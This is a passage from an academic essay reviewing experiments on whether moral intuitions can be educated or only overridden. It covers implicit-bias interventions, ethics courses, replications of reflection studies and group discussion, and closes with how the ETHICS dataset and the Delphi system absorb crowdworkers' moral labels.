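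A person's own later judgement of what they did is the feedback closest to what Sauer has in mind. The boy might feel ashamed that night, and his shame could offset the encouragement of the laughter. Maier and colleagues propose that people learn from their own evaluation of what they did, which depends only partly on the outcome. But if the boy evaluates his jokes by the standards his friends taught him, he will still approve of them that night.

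Railton's account gives some reason to hope that experience can correct prejudice, because a prejudice often includes expectations that can turn out to be wrong. Someone who expects immigrants to be hostile may react differently after several friendly conversations with them. Someone who avoids immigrants is less likely to change, as is someone who already expects them to be friendly but still thinks they don't belong. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* argues against Railton that philosophers need to give reasons to trust their intuitions before relying on them, even if a sophisticated learning process produced those intuitions.

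### Four signs that an intuition has changed

If Ruth only overrides her old reaction, she needs time and attention to do it, and she has to recognise that her argument applies. Without these, her old answer should tend to return. If her intuition itself has changed, the new response should appear under time pressure, persist during a distracting task, carry over to new cases and last for weeks.

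Researchers can combine time pressure and distraction in a two-response design. Participants answer a question within a few seconds, often while trying to remember a pattern of dots, and then answer it again with no deadline and nothing to remember. If a course changed only their second answers, they probably learned to override their intuitions, but if it changed their first answers too, the intuitions themselves may have changed.

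The right deadline is hard to set, because the same limit may leave a fast reader time to reason and force a slow one to guess. Some people ignore the dots, and others find them so distracting that they answer almost at random. Giving a quick answer may also make people reluctant to change it. A comparison group that didn't take the course would help with some of these problems, since its members would face the same deadline and dots.

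To test whether the response carries over to new cases, researchers can use stories that the course never mentioned, including some about meals that caused no suffering. People can apply a memorised argument to new stories too, so they should have to answer within a short time limit. A test several weeks later needs the same limit, because someone who has learned the answer to the Monty Hall problem may remember it for years while the odds still feel even. Some people also drop out before a delayed test, and those who return may have changed their minds because of other experiences.

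Implicit measures avoid asking people for a verdict. In the best-known one, the Implicit Association Test, people use two keys to sort words or pictures as fast as they can. If Ruth is quicker when pictures of meat share a key with unpleasant words than with pleasant ones, she probably associates meat with something bad. However, the same person's score can vary considerably between occasions. Associations also aren't necessarily moral, and neither are bodily reactions such as narrowed blood vessels.

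Even all four signs together would not completely rule out override, because a correction can become automatic while the old intuition stays in place. Researchers might still detect the old reaction if Ruth answered more slowly or felt less sure than someone who had never found steak appealing.

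## Tests of teaching before the case, 2001 to now

Sauer holds that people can educate their intuitions in advance, through the experiences they seek out and the plans they make. Since 2001, psychologists have tested several ways of doing this, mostly on racial bias, and others have measured how university ethics courses affect students' moral views. Neither group has quite tested his claim, because the bias researchers measured quick reactions that were not clearly moral, while those studying ethics courses measured moral judgements that students had plenty of time to think about.

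### A seminar and a roommate

Sauer's most dramatic example is a seminar on racism taught by an African American professor. In two experiments reported in *"Unlearning" Automatic Biases*, Rudman, Ashmore and Gary (2001) found that the students' bias fell compared with that of control students, both in what they said and on implicit tests.

According to Adams, Devos and Rivera (2014), one comparison group took a large lecture course with the same instructor, which makes it less likely that simply having a Black professor explains this. But students probably get to know their teacher better in a seminar than in a lecture hall.

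Students whose stated attitudes improved most tended to show signs that their thinking had changed, while those whose implicit bias fell most tended to show signs that their feelings had changed. Rudman and colleagues suggested that changing feelings may be the better way to reduce automatic bias. This would be a problem for Sauer if the arguments in the seminar affected only what students said, but less of a problem if some arguments work by changing how a person feels, as when Ruth describes the shed where the animal lived and Sam winces.

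Shook and Fazio (2008), in *Interracial Roommate Relationships*, avoided the problem that students chose the course by studying White first-year students whose college had randomly assigned them a White or an African American roommate. They measured the students' automatic racial attitudes in the first two weeks of term and again in the last two. Lai, Skinner and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing Implicit Racial Preferences*, list this study and Rudman's among the few that changed implicit attitudes through prolonged everyday experience. The roommate study involved no teaching, so it is evidence that exposure can change attitudes, not that reasons can, although a university could have good reasons for pairing students this way.

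Both studies come closer than a questionnaire to testing a quick reaction, but they give much less evidence about whether the change lasts. Lai and colleagues point out that most studies of this kind took their final measurement while the experience was still going on. The students, for example, were measured in the last two weeks of term, when they were still sharing a room.

### If-then plans and other brief methods

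Gollwitzer's if-then plans would be a much easier way to educate an intuition, if they really are "instant habits". Lai and colleagues tested whether one such plan and eight other methods have a lasting effect on racial bias. All nine had done well in an earlier contest, in which Lai and others compared 17 methods and one sham on the Implicit Association Test. The race version of this test compares how quickly people pair White and Black faces with good and bad words.

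Most of the methods that failed in that contest asked people to reflect on equality or to take the perspective of Black people. Of the five methods that appealed to egalitarian values, only one worked. It had participants read and summarise a case for multiculturalism, but it also told them to think "Black = Good" while they took the test. So the methods closest to giving people a moral reason were among the least effective, even in the first few minutes.

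In 2013 and 2014, more than 6,300 students who were not Black took part in two new experiments. Each student tried one of the nine methods or none, then took the test immediately and again about two or three days later on average. The table combines both experiments and gives the reduction in bias, compared with students who tried no method, as a fraction of a standard deviation.

| What the students did | Immediately | After the delay |
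|---|---|---|
| Followed instructions for faking the test (the sham) | 1.03 | 0.03 |
| Read a vivid story in which a White man attacks them and a Black man rescues them | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| Made an if-then plan | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Practised the test with admired Black people and infamous White people | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Played simulated dodgeball with Black teammates against White cheats | 0.39 | 0.09 |
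| Imagined surviving a nuclear war with Black friends and White enemies | 0.32 | −0.02 |
| Read and wrote in favour of multiculturalism | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| Pressed a key when a Black face appeared with a good word | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Saw Black faces paired with good words and White faces with bad ones | 0.15 | 0.01 |

The if-then plan was "If I see a Black face, then I will respond by thinking 'good.'" It came closest to having a lasting effect, but it missed the strict threshold the researchers had set because they were running so many tests, and they thought the result was probably a false positive. The second experiment was large enough that it would probably have detected a lasting effect of about a fifth of a standard deviation, but it could have missed a smaller one. Students who returned early showed no more lasting change than those who returned late, so most of the effect had apparently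 gone within a day or so.

Students in the sham group learned to slow down when "Black" and "bad" shared a key, and to speed up when "White" and "bad" did. This moved their scores about twice as far as the best genuine method did, and presumably changed nobody's feelings about race. A person who knows what to do can therefore override her reaction even on a test that demands fast answers. Some of the genuine methods may have worked partly in this way, since students had instructions about what to think or remember during the test. Those who read the vivid story, for example, were told to keep it in mind.

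This makes answers given under time pressure weaker evidence that an intuition has changed, at least when people take the test straight after the lesson. Testing after a delay is more informative because the instructions are no longer fresh, and by then all nine methods had failed.

### Why brief teaching might fade

One explanation is that a few minutes of teaching can't outweigh years of experience. Under the learning rule in the previous section, a single dinner changed Ruth's reaction only a little, and she would lose even that change if she went back to surroundings that taught her the opposite. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) similarly suggests that if the pairings people meet in everyday life create and maintain their associations, going back to everyday life will probably undo what happened in the laboratory.

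Longer lessons do not reliably solve the problem. In 2012, Patricia Devine and colleagues reported that an hour-long programme combining several of these methods still reduced implicit bias after 12 weeks. According to Lai and colleagues, later studies with larger samples failed to replicate this.

Neto and colleagues (2015) had a more encouraging result with sixth-graders who spent six months learning about the music and culture of Cape Verde. Up to two years after the programme ended, these children still showed less prejudice against dark-skinned people than children who had not taken part, on both implicit and explicit measures. Of all these studies, this one gives the best evidence that a change can last. It doesn't show whether the children's age or the length of the programme mattered more, and the music may have changed what they liked without giving them reasons.

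Age might matter because a reaction is easier to form than to replace. In experiments reported by Gregg (2006), people readily acquired new automatic preferences, whether they learned from concrete examples or were asked to suppose that something was true. Once formed, these automatic preferences were hard to reverse by either method, although the preferences people stated were not. If moral intuitions are similar, ex ante education should work best before a child has any reaction to the kind of case in question. Ruth took her course on animal ethics after about twenty years of meals, which had probably already shaped her reactions to eating animals.

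### Are implicit associations moral intuitions?

An implicit association is not the same thing as a moral intuition, which limits how much the evidence on implicit bias matters to Sauer. Ruth might associate steak with pleasure, and so have a favourable score, but still feel at once that eating it would be wrong.

The students in the second experiment had, on average, an implicit preference for White people. But they also scored an average of 5.65 out of 7 on a questionnaire about how much it mattered to them personally to respond without prejudice. Most of them would probably have felt immediately that a landlord who turned away a Black tenant was doing something wrong. If so, their moral intuition about racism was already sound, even though their implicit association needed educating.

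An association can still affect which moral intuition a person has. For example, a teacher who associates Black boys with danger may see a shove from a Black boy as an assault and the same shove from a White boy as horseplay. Changing the association would then change her moral reaction, much as a new schema would.

But there is little evidence that changing associations has such effects. Forscher and colleagues combined 492 studies with 87,418 participants. Many of the methods changed implicit measures, usually by less than 0.3 of a standard deviation, and the true effects may be smaller still because studies with disappointing results seem to be missing. The methods had mostly trivial effects on behaviour. In the 63 samples that allowed them to check, the researchers found no sign that changes in associations led to changes in behaviour. They caution that the samples were few and that the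 behaviour measured may not have been the kind that associations influence.

They also found that tasks that drained people's mental resources worsened bias scores, at least among students. This suggests that people normally make some effort to control their answers even on an implicit test, so a better score could reflect better control.

Only 17 of the 598 samples in the analysis were taught over more than one session, and only 38 were tested again after the first session. Sauer's account depends on repetition over a long period, which this literature has barely examined. The results are good reason to doubt that one vivid story or one if-then plan educates an intuition, but weak evidence about what ten years of moral upbringing can do.

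### What ethics courses change

University ethics courses last longer and deal directly with moral questions. *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition* (Oktar, Lerner and colleagues, 2023) summarises two meta-analyses of such courses. Waples and colleagues (2009) combined 38 studies of business ethics courses and found an average gain of 0.29 of a standard deviation. Watts and colleagues (2017) combined 150 studies of ethics courses in the sciences and found a gain of 0.48. These gains would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 61st and 68th percentiles respectively, and are close to the gains from Kohlbergian discussions of dilemmas.

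Students who took the courses became more aware of ethical issues such as conflicts of interest. They also answered dilemmas more reflectively and were more likely to give the answers accepted in their field, for example about doing research without an ethics board's approval. Awareness comes closest to what Narvaez and Lapsley meant by moral perception. But a student who takes an ethics test at the end of an ethics course knows to look for ethical issues. Narvaez's non-chronics also thought about kindness when prompted. To find out if the course had made a moral schema more accessible, researchers would have to see whether students notice a conflict of interest during an ordinary working day.

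The Riverside studies of meat ethics followed students into daily life and found that they bought less meat after a classroom discussion, so the effect carried over to a different setting. A student buying lunch may be hungry, in a hurry or talking to friends, so the fall in purchases also partly substitutes for a test under distraction. But a student in the queue still has time to remember Rachels's argument, and nobody tested how students would react under time pressure to a case the class had never discussed.

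### A semester of moral philosophy

Oktar and colleagues investigated whether students change their minds, and why. They recruited 137 volunteers from an introductory moral philosophy course at Princeton, and 62 students from psychology courses as a control group. At the beginning and end of the semester, both groups rated 14 controversial practices from 1 (morally wrong in most or all cases) to 7 (morally right in most or all cases). The practices included eating meat, abortion, the death penalty and buying luxuries instead of giving to charity.

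After each rating, students said how confident they were, how far the judgement was "based on deliberation/analysis", and how far it was "based on intuition/emotion". The last two were separate questions, so a student could rate both highly.

The researchers measured how far each view moved and ignored the direction, because philosophy might reasonably lead one student to approve of euthanasia and another to reject it. A student who went from 3 to 5 and one who went from 5 to 3 would both count as moving two points. By this measure, someone who answers at random also appears to change her mind, so the control group matters. If both groups were equally erratic, any extra movement among the philosophy students was probably due to the course.

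The philosophy students' views moved about a quarter of a point more than the control group's. Compared with the control group, they also came to report deliberating more (by 0.58 of a point), relying less on intuition (by 0.23) and feeling more confident (by 0.34). They were more likely to switch from one side of the scale to the other. Views on eating meat changed a great deal, while views on abortion hardly changed.

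An increase in deliberation predicted greater confidence among the students, but not a change of view. Some of these students may, like Haidt's lawyer, have found better arguments for what they already thought, while others may have examined a view carefully and found it sound.

Only a fall in reported reliance on intuition predicted a change of view. The students who changed their views most had relied heavily on intuition about an issue at the start and hardly at all by the end. Oktar and colleagues think the course, which presented arguments on both sides, gave these students a reason to doubt their first reactions. They argue that this pattern doesn't fit a strictly intuitionist theory, which predicts that the students with the weakest intuitions would change most.

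Peer pressure does not seem to be the main explanation. On eating meat and buying luxuries, where views changed most, the class began in broad agreement and ended divided. The instructor kept his own views private and disagreed with some of the changes. This is reassuring because students in the Riverside studies seemed to move towards the opinions of a vegetarian teaching assistant.

### Did the students educate their intuitions or override them?

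Suppose Ruth had taken part and moved from 6 to 2 on eating meat. If the course had educated her intuition, eating steak would now seem wrong to her, and she could truthfully say that her new judgement was based on intuition. Her reliance on intuition might dip while she was making up her mind, but it need not end up lower. If she had instead learned to override her intuition, she would say that she no longer went by how eating steak seemed to her, which is closer to what the Princeton students reported.

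Oktar and colleagues also describe the students as "discounting" their intuitions, which suggests that the students still had them. On this reading, the course taught students to distrust their moral intuitions, much as a maths lesson teaches people to distrust their intuition about the Monty Hall problem.

The evidence for this is not strong, however, because the link between intuition and change was small on average. When a student's reported reliance on intuition about an issue fell by one point, her view of it moved only about 0.04 of a point more, although the link was stronger among those who began with a high rating. Most of the movement in students' views therefore had some other source. The study was also too small to show whether the pattern held for each controversy or only a few.

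Students may not know what their judgements are based on, just as most of the volunteers given the dummy pill seemed not to know why they could bear stronger shocks. A philosophy course also teaches students that "it just seems wrong" is a poor answer, so by December a student might describe the same judgement as more analytical. Even if her report was accurate, she might rely less on an intuition because it had faded, which would be closer to educating the intuition than to overriding it.

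The order of events is also uncertain, because Oktar and colleagues measured views and reliance on intuition at the same two points. A student might have stopped trusting her intuition and then changed her mind, or she might have changed her mind because of a fact about farming and then decided that her intuition had been unreliable.

The researchers also did not assign students to the course at random. The two groups had similar views and thinking styles at the start, and the main results remained after the researchers adjusted for the larger share of men in the philosophy group. But people who choose to study ethics may be more willing to change their minds in ways that these scales don't measure. About 7% of the philosophy volunteers did not complete both questionnaires, compared with about 23% of the control group, so the students who remained in each group may also have differed.

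One part of the study compared groups within the course. Half of the philosophy students spent some of their weekly discussions reflecting on how intuition can bias judgement, while the other half reflected on that week's material. If moral views change because students come to doubt their intuitions, the first half's views should have changed more. The researchers found almost no difference, but say the exercise may have been ineffective or the groups too small. That makes the result hard to interpret, although this was the most direct test of their explanation.

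The study provides little evidence about any of the four signs. Students had no time limit and no distracting task. The questionnaire included two topics that the class never reached, seatbelt laws and vaccine mandates, and the students' views on these did not change. This hints that the course did not alter moral reactions in general, but two topics are very few, and discussing seatbelt laws might not have changed the students' views on them either.

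Oktar and colleagues defend their use of self-report partly by citing the 2020 meat ethics experiment as evidence that people's stated moral views closely match their behaviour. The later Riverside study supports this less, because students who called factory-farmed meat unethical bought it almost as often as those who did not.

Sauer could reply, as he could to Alexander, that the study ended too soon. If correction eventually becomes a student's first reaction, her reported reliance on intuition should fall and then recover, while her new view stays the same. A student who gave up meat in her first year might say by her fourth that she no longer needs the argument. Oktar and colleagues took their last measurement when the course ended, so they could have observed the fall but not the recovery.

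## Tests of reflection and dialogue after the first reaction, 2012 to now

Oktar and colleagues followed students for a semester, but most experiments on ex post education last less than an hour. In a typical one, people read a moral story, the researchers prompt some of them to reflect, and everyone rates the act once. Sauer claims that reflecting on one intuition affects the next, so a single rating can support his claim only indirectly. Other researchers have also failed to replicate some of the best-known results.

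### Solving puzzles before judging dilemmas

In *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment* (2012), Joseph Paxton, Lyle Ungar and Joshua Greene tried to put people in a reflective frame of mind with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

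Half of the participants solved the puzzles before judging three moral dilemmas, and half solved them afterwards. In one dilemma, the captain of a damaged submarine can save his crew only by shooting a sailor who is already dying, to save oxygen. In another, a mother hiding in a cellar must smother her crying baby, or soldiers will find and kill everyone there. Participants rated the killing from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Greene thinks that people recoil from such acts automatically and accept them only if they override that reaction by counting the lives saved. If he is right, and the puzzles made people more reflective, those who began with the puzzles should have rated the killings more acceptable.

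They did, by about half a point, but the result barely reached statistical significance. Pereira (2024), in *Replication of Experiment 1 by Paxton, Unger, and Greene (2012, Cognitive Science)*, lists several later attempts to replicate it and adds one of his own. The table gives the average ratings.

| Experiment | Participants | Puzzles first | Dilemmas first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paxton and colleagues, 2012 | 92 | 3.77 | 3.25 |
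| Attie and Knobe, 2017 | about 300 | 3.19 | 2.99 |
| Fereday, 2019 | 84 | 3.54 | 3.66 |
| Pereira, 2024 | 160 | 2.74 | 2.96 |

None of the three later differences was statistically significant, and two were in the opposite direction from the original result. Attie and Knobe were part of a project in which Cova (2018) and colleagues repeated 40 studies in experimental philosophy. About 70% of those studies replicated, so this failure was not typical of the field. FORRT's online atlas of replications, in its entry on *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, also records a failure in Boyce and colleagues' 2023 analysis of student replication projects. Pereira lists one success, which Paxton and others reported in 2014 using a different dilemma.

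Many people who take online studies already know the bat-and-ball problem, so Pereira tried to make the effect more likely to appear by using less familiar questions, such as how many of each animal Moses took on the ark. (The answer is none, because it was Noah.) The new questions did not change the result.

These failures are stronger evidence that the puzzles are a poor way to prompt moral reflection than that reflection has no effect on moral judgements. Nobody asked the participants to think again about the submarine or the baby, and working carefully through a puzzle about the price of a ball may not change how a person then judges a killing.

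### A strong argument and two minutes to consider it

The second experiment by Paxton and colleagues comes closer to what Sauer means by ex post education, because it gave people a reason relevant to the case. 142 participants read the story of Julie and Mark, siblings who have sex once, followed by an argument that the siblings did nothing wrong. Some read a weak argument, roughly that sex expresses love and more love in the world is good. Others read a stronger argument that people evolved to find incest disgusting because inbreeding harms children, so the disgust is no reason to condemn a couple who used contraception. Participants then rated the siblings' behaviour either immediately or after two minutes' thought.

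The stronger argument made people more accepting only if they had the two minutes. This suggested that reasons can affect even the verdict that Haidt's students had seemed unable to justify, if people have time to take them in. The effect was small, accounting for about 4% of the variation in ratings.

Jonáš Herec and colleagues in the Czech Republic repeated the experiment twice and reported both attempts in *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022), which has the same main title as the original paper. *Reflektování a usuzování v morálním rozhodování*, an earlier account by Herec, Sýkora and colleagues, describes the first attempt. They tested 347 students at Masaryk University, who answered on their phones after lectures. They chose a sample size that gave them a 90% chance of detecting an effect three-quarters as large as the original.

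Without extra time, students rated the siblings an average of 2.37 out of 7 after the weak argument and 2.52 after the strong one. With two minutes to think, the averages were 2.23 and 2.37. In each case the average was about a seventh of a point higher after the strong argument, a difference that could easily be chance, and the extra time did not increase the argument's effect. In the second attempt, with 717 students, the strong argument had a detectable but very small effect, which again did not depend on the time.

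Herec and colleagues suggest that their students were less liberal than the original participants, because their students condemned the siblings more severely. About 65% of them chose one of the two lowest ratings. People with such firm views may be hard to persuade in two minutes. The argument may also not have addressed their reasons, since it deals with disgust and inbreeding, whereas most of Royzman and colleagues' students expected the siblings' relationship to suffer. Stanley (2019) similarly found that many people's judgements of taboo acts like the siblings' depend on how likely they think harm is.

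Even if the original result had held up, it would still have faced Alexander's objection that people may have changed their verdict but not their intuition. The strong argument seems likely to have this effect, because it gives a reason to discount the disgust but does nothing to remove it.

### Looking for reasons before deciding, and after

Researchers can also ask people to come up with their own reasons. In *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* (2023), Ng, Luke and Gawronski had people judge 48 short stories. They told some to go with their gut. They asked others to think of reasons that would justify each answer, and warned them that they would have to explain themselves at the end.

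The stories covered 12 situations in four versions. In some versions the act caused harm, which a moral norm forbids, and in others it prevented harm, which a norm requires. In each case its benefits might be larger or smaller than its costs. This let the researchers estimate three influences on a person's answers. In their model, consequences settle an answer with probability C. If they don't, a moral norm settles it with probability N. If neither does, the person falls back on a general leaning, and prefers to do nothing with probability I. In a story like the footbridge case, where a norm forbids an act that would do more good than harm, the chance that someone accepts the act is therefore

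C + (1 − C) × (1 − N) × (1 − I)

The third and largest experiment had 503 participants. The gut group's estimates were C = 0.27, N = 0.61 and I = 0.55, which give a 40% chance of accepting the act. The estimates for the group looking for reasons were 0.25, 0.67 and 0.59, which give a 35% chance. The groups actually accepted such acts 39% and 35% of the time.

The main finding is that N rose in all three experiments, by 0.54, 0.36 and 0.36 of a standard deviation, while the effects on C and I were inconsistent. In the third experiment, people who took a moment to think about their gut reactions followed norms no more than people who relied on them. The groups took about equally long, so the effect seems to depend more on what people thought about than on how long they thought.

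This is some evidence against the view that people only invent reasons after they judge, since looking for reasons beforehand changed their answers. Haidt could reply that people who expect to defend an answer will choose one that is easy to defend, such as "killing is wrong". The experiments can't rule this out, because the people who looked for reasons also expected to explain their answers.

They don't show what happened to anyone's intuitions either. The gut group had no deadline and took about 27 seconds per story, including reading, which left plenty of time to reconsider. Nobody in the reasons group later judged new stories without the instruction, so it is unclear whether the reasons affected later judgements.

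Reasons seem to have less effect once a person has answered. In experiments published in 2018 and described by Ng and colleagues, Matthew Stanley and others asked people to decide what to do in a dilemma and then evaluate reasons for their choice, against it, or both. People rarely reversed their decisions, even when they had considered only reasons against them. This resembles Haidt's picture of moral reasoning as a lawyer defending a client, though some people may have already thought of the opposing reasons and found them weaker.

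Ng's participants moved towards moral norms, while Greene expected reflection to move people away from them. Other experiments do little to settle which way reflection moves people. In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, people who had to answer quickly chose the option that saves more lives 48.6% of the time, and people who had to wait chose it 45.3% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. A distracting task had no general effect either. The review *Beyond Trolleyology* concludes that researchers have cited the evidence for Greene's view selectively and that the findings as a whole are mixed.

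Bence Bago and Wim De Neys used the two-response design to compare people's answers before and after reflection. In *The Intuitive Greater Good* (2019), they reported that most people who finally chose to save more lives had already made that choice in their hurried first answer, so deliberation seldom led to it by overturning an opposite one. Some people apparently find it intuitive to save the larger number, although the experiment doesn't show whether they originally acquired that intuition through reasoning.

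### Changing a feeling and changing a principle

In *Liberating Reason from the Passions* (2012), Matthew Feinberg and colleagues studied reappraisal, which means thinking about an upsetting situation in a way that makes it less upsetting. People who said they often did this were less likely to condemn disgusting but harmless acts. Participants who were told to reappraise their reactions to an emotional film also condemned fewer such acts afterwards than those who just watched it.

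If a person feels less disgust when she reads about an act, her quick reaction to it may be weaker, leaving her less to override. That would be the nearest thing to a changed intuition in the experiments so far. But as Alexander pointed out, the researchers themselves thought people were overriding their intuitions, and they had no evidence that the reactions would still be weaker a week later.

Reappraisal also differs from education. Ruth could reduce her unease about steak by thinking of it as grams of protein, without learning anything about cattle.

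Zachary Horne, Derek Powell and John Hummel got people to revise a moral belief by showing them one counterexample. In *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision* (2015), participants strongly agreed with a principle about saving the most lives. They then read a dilemma in which nearly everybody rejects the act that would save the most lives, much as most people reject a surgeon killing a healthy patient to give his organs to several others. Afterwards they agreed less with the principle, and the change persisted several hours later.

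Reflection clearly changed what participants believed here. They found that their principle clashed with a strong intuition, and they gave up part of the principle. Rawls would have recognised this as part of reaching a considered judgement. But it shows only half of what Sauer needs, since he wants reasons to change intuitions as well. People can also resolve such a clash by keeping a mistaken intuition and giving up a sound principle. If Ruth had met a good argument against eating meat while eating steak still seemed obviously fine to her, she might have treated steak as a counterexample and rejected the argument.

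### Philosophers who have reflected for years

If repeated reflection educates intuitions, the effect should be easier to see in people who have spent their careers reflecting than in participants in short experiments. Eric Schwitzgebel, one of the Riverside researchers, and Fiery Cushman, who proposed the theory of learned aversions, tested whether the order in which professional philosophers saw moral cases affected their judgements.

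People tend to judge flipping a switch more harshly if they have just considered pushing the man off the footbridge than if they consider the switch first. The order is irrelevant to whether either act is right, so it shouldn't affect a well-founded judgement. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that order affected philosophers' judgements at least as much as other people's, and even influenced which general principles the philosophers accepted afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* cites this result as a sign of how badly people can reason about morality.

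In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether the order of the cases affected philosophers' judgments because they answered carelessly. They made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case. The order affected these participants just as much as the others. It also had as much effect on philosophers who said they were experts on these issues, and on those who said they already had a stable opinion.

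These results count against the idea that years of reflection make moral intuitions reliable in general, but less against the idea that reflection can educate some of them. Trolley cases are deliberately hard and philosophers disagree about the answers, so long practice with them comes without agreed feedback. Kahneman and Klein would have predicted that such practice does not make intuitions reliable. An order effect may also come from reasoning. A philosopher who has just said that it is wrong to push the man may judge the switch more harshly to be consistent. Her verdict on the switch could then change with the order of the cases even if her intuition about it stayed the same.

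Schwitzgebel also studied how ethicists behave. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), he and Joshua Rust reported that 60% of the ethicists they surveyed thought it bad to regularly eat the meat of mammals, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37% of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 45% of the professors outside philosophy, a difference that could be due to chance. Sneddon (2020) reviewed this research and concluded that nobody had found evidence that reflection during or after an education in ethics affects behaviour.

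That conclusion now looks too strong in the case of eating meat. In a similar survey of professors in German-speaking countries, Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner found that ethicists behaved no better than other professors on most issues but reported eating less meat. The Riverside students also bought less meat after a single class. One reason may be that people who decide against meat can practise that decision at almost every meal, while philosophers can rarely practise their views about trolley problems.

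### Conversation with other people and with chatbots

Haidt expected people to change one another's minds more often than they change their own. *Many Heads Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2022), by Anita Keshmirian, Ophelia Deroy and Bahador Bahrami, tested the effect of discussion. People judged dilemmas privately, discussed them in groups of four or five and gave a joint answer, then judged them privately again. Groups were more willing to break a moral rule for the greater good than their members had been in private. When people judged alone again, they were less willing than their group had been. The researchers think that company temporarily lightens the burden of breaking a rule. In a second experiment, people did report less anxiety during and after the discussion.

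Conversations can have more lasting effects, though perhaps not because of the arguments in them. In one experiment from *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, 2020), canvassers visited voters at home to discuss the treatment of unauthorised immigrants. When canvassers gave only arguments, the conversations had no detectable effect. Other canvassers also listened without judging and swapped personal stories with the voter, for example about a time when someone had shown them compassion. Four months later, the voters they had spoken to were still slightly less hostile to unauthorised immigrants. The effect was about 0.08 of a standard deviation, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 53rd percentile.

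This is among the best evidence that a conversation about a moral question can have a lasting effect, partly because the follow-up surveys appeared unrelated to the visit. The effect fits Haidt's view that persuasion works by prompting new feelings. It is also compatible with Sauer's view, because a story can give someone a reason too. A voter who remembers needing help may see more clearly what it is like for an immigrant to need it. But the surveys let people answer at their own pace, so a voter might have felt the old hostility first and then remembered the conversation before answering.

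Several recent experiments replace the canvasser with a chatbot. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate social and political questions online with either a person or OpenAI's language model GPT-4. They recorded people's agreement with a position before and immediately after the debate. When GPT-4 had a few facts about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, it changed opinions more than human debaters did. This is a concern for anyone who trains a system on the judgements of people who talk to chatbots. But the result provides little evidence about moral education, because the researchers measured neither quick reactions nor later opinions.

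### Where the evidence of changed intuitions is missing

The table sorts the experiments by the strongest conclusion their results can support. A result belongs under "cannot tell" if people's answers changed but either a new intuition or an override could explain the change.

| What changed | Experiments |
|---|---|
| No reliable change in verdicts | Puzzles before dilemmas, in the replications; the argument about Julie and Mark, in the first Czech replication; reasons considered after deciding (Stanley and others, 2018) |
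| Verdict or principle changed, intuition probably did not | One counterexample (Horne and colleagues); group discussion (Keshmirian and colleagues) |
| Cannot tell | Looking for reasons before deciding (Ng and colleagues); the strong argument in the second Czech replication; reappraisal (Feinberg and colleagues); exchanging stories (Kalla and Broockman); debating a chatbot (Salvi and colleagues) |
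| Intuition changed | None clearly |

Putting group discussion in the second row is a judgement call. People moved back towards their own view soon after leaving the group, which would be surprising if the discussion had given them a new intuition. The philosophers don't fit in any row, because Schwitzgebel and Cushman compared them with other people instead of tracking them from before their training.

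The row for changed intuitions is nearly empty, and reappraisal is the closest candidate for it. This is weak evidence that reflection and conversation leave intuitions unchanged, because hardly any of these experiments could have detected a change. Kalla and Broockman found an effect that lasted for months, but they did not make people answer quickly. Bago and De Neys did, but they did not teach participants anything. A good candidate for the last row would be a finding that voters who had talked to a canvasser four months earlier were also less hostile when they had three seconds to judge an unfamiliar case.

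## How learning systems take in people's quick judgements

Even when psychologists can question the same people again, they struggle to tell whether an intuition has changed or is being overridden. Someone who trains a system on moral labels usually has less evidence: a story, a verdict and perhaps a count of how many people agreed. By 2021, one dataset contained more than a million such labels, but it recorded little more about how people reached their verdicts.

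### Labels and votes in ETHICS

For the short stories in ETHICS, a dataset of everyday moral judgements, Hendrycks and colleagues had five online workers relabel each story and kept it if at least four agreed. The researchers don't mention a deadline or a stage at which workers reconsidered their labels. Because the site pays by the task, workers had some reason to hurry, so many labels were probably first reactions.

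The longer stories came from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and others vote on whether they were in the wrong. The researchers added up the upvotes for each verdict, and kept stories with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement. These voters could take as long as they liked and read one another's arguments first. Some may have thought carefully about their verdicts, while others may have just copied the majority. The researchers kept only the winning verdict, so a story on which everyone agreed at once looks the same as one where a good argument changed people's minds.

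For some labels, the researchers asked workers to rank situations by how pleasant a typical American would find them, so these rankings partly record guesses about other people rather than the workers' own views.

Models trained on such clear cases were poor at recognising unclear ones. Hendrycks and colleagues tested whether a model's uncertainty could be used to tell ordinary stories from about 1,000 stories that had split the Reddit voters. Three models scored between 56% and 69%, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. Such a system may give a confident verdict on a question that people still disagree about.

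### Delphi and its critics

In October 2021, the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a system that answers moral questions in a few words. Its makers had combined part of ETHICS with several other datasets into the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgements. According to *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), which introduced the system, the Norm Bank used the crowdworkers' judgements "as is".

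A little over three years later, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) reported in the journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, that the labels came mainly from educated White crowdworkers in the United States. The researchers had no direct access to the original workers, so they couldn't ask how anyone had reached a verdict. They produced many of the 1.7 million items using largely automatic rules. For example, they turned "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into a statement that doing so is rude, and trained Delphi to disagree with it.

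Delphi matched the crowdworkers' labels on 92.8% of examples it had not trained on, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4. Its answers also changed with context. It called killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong.

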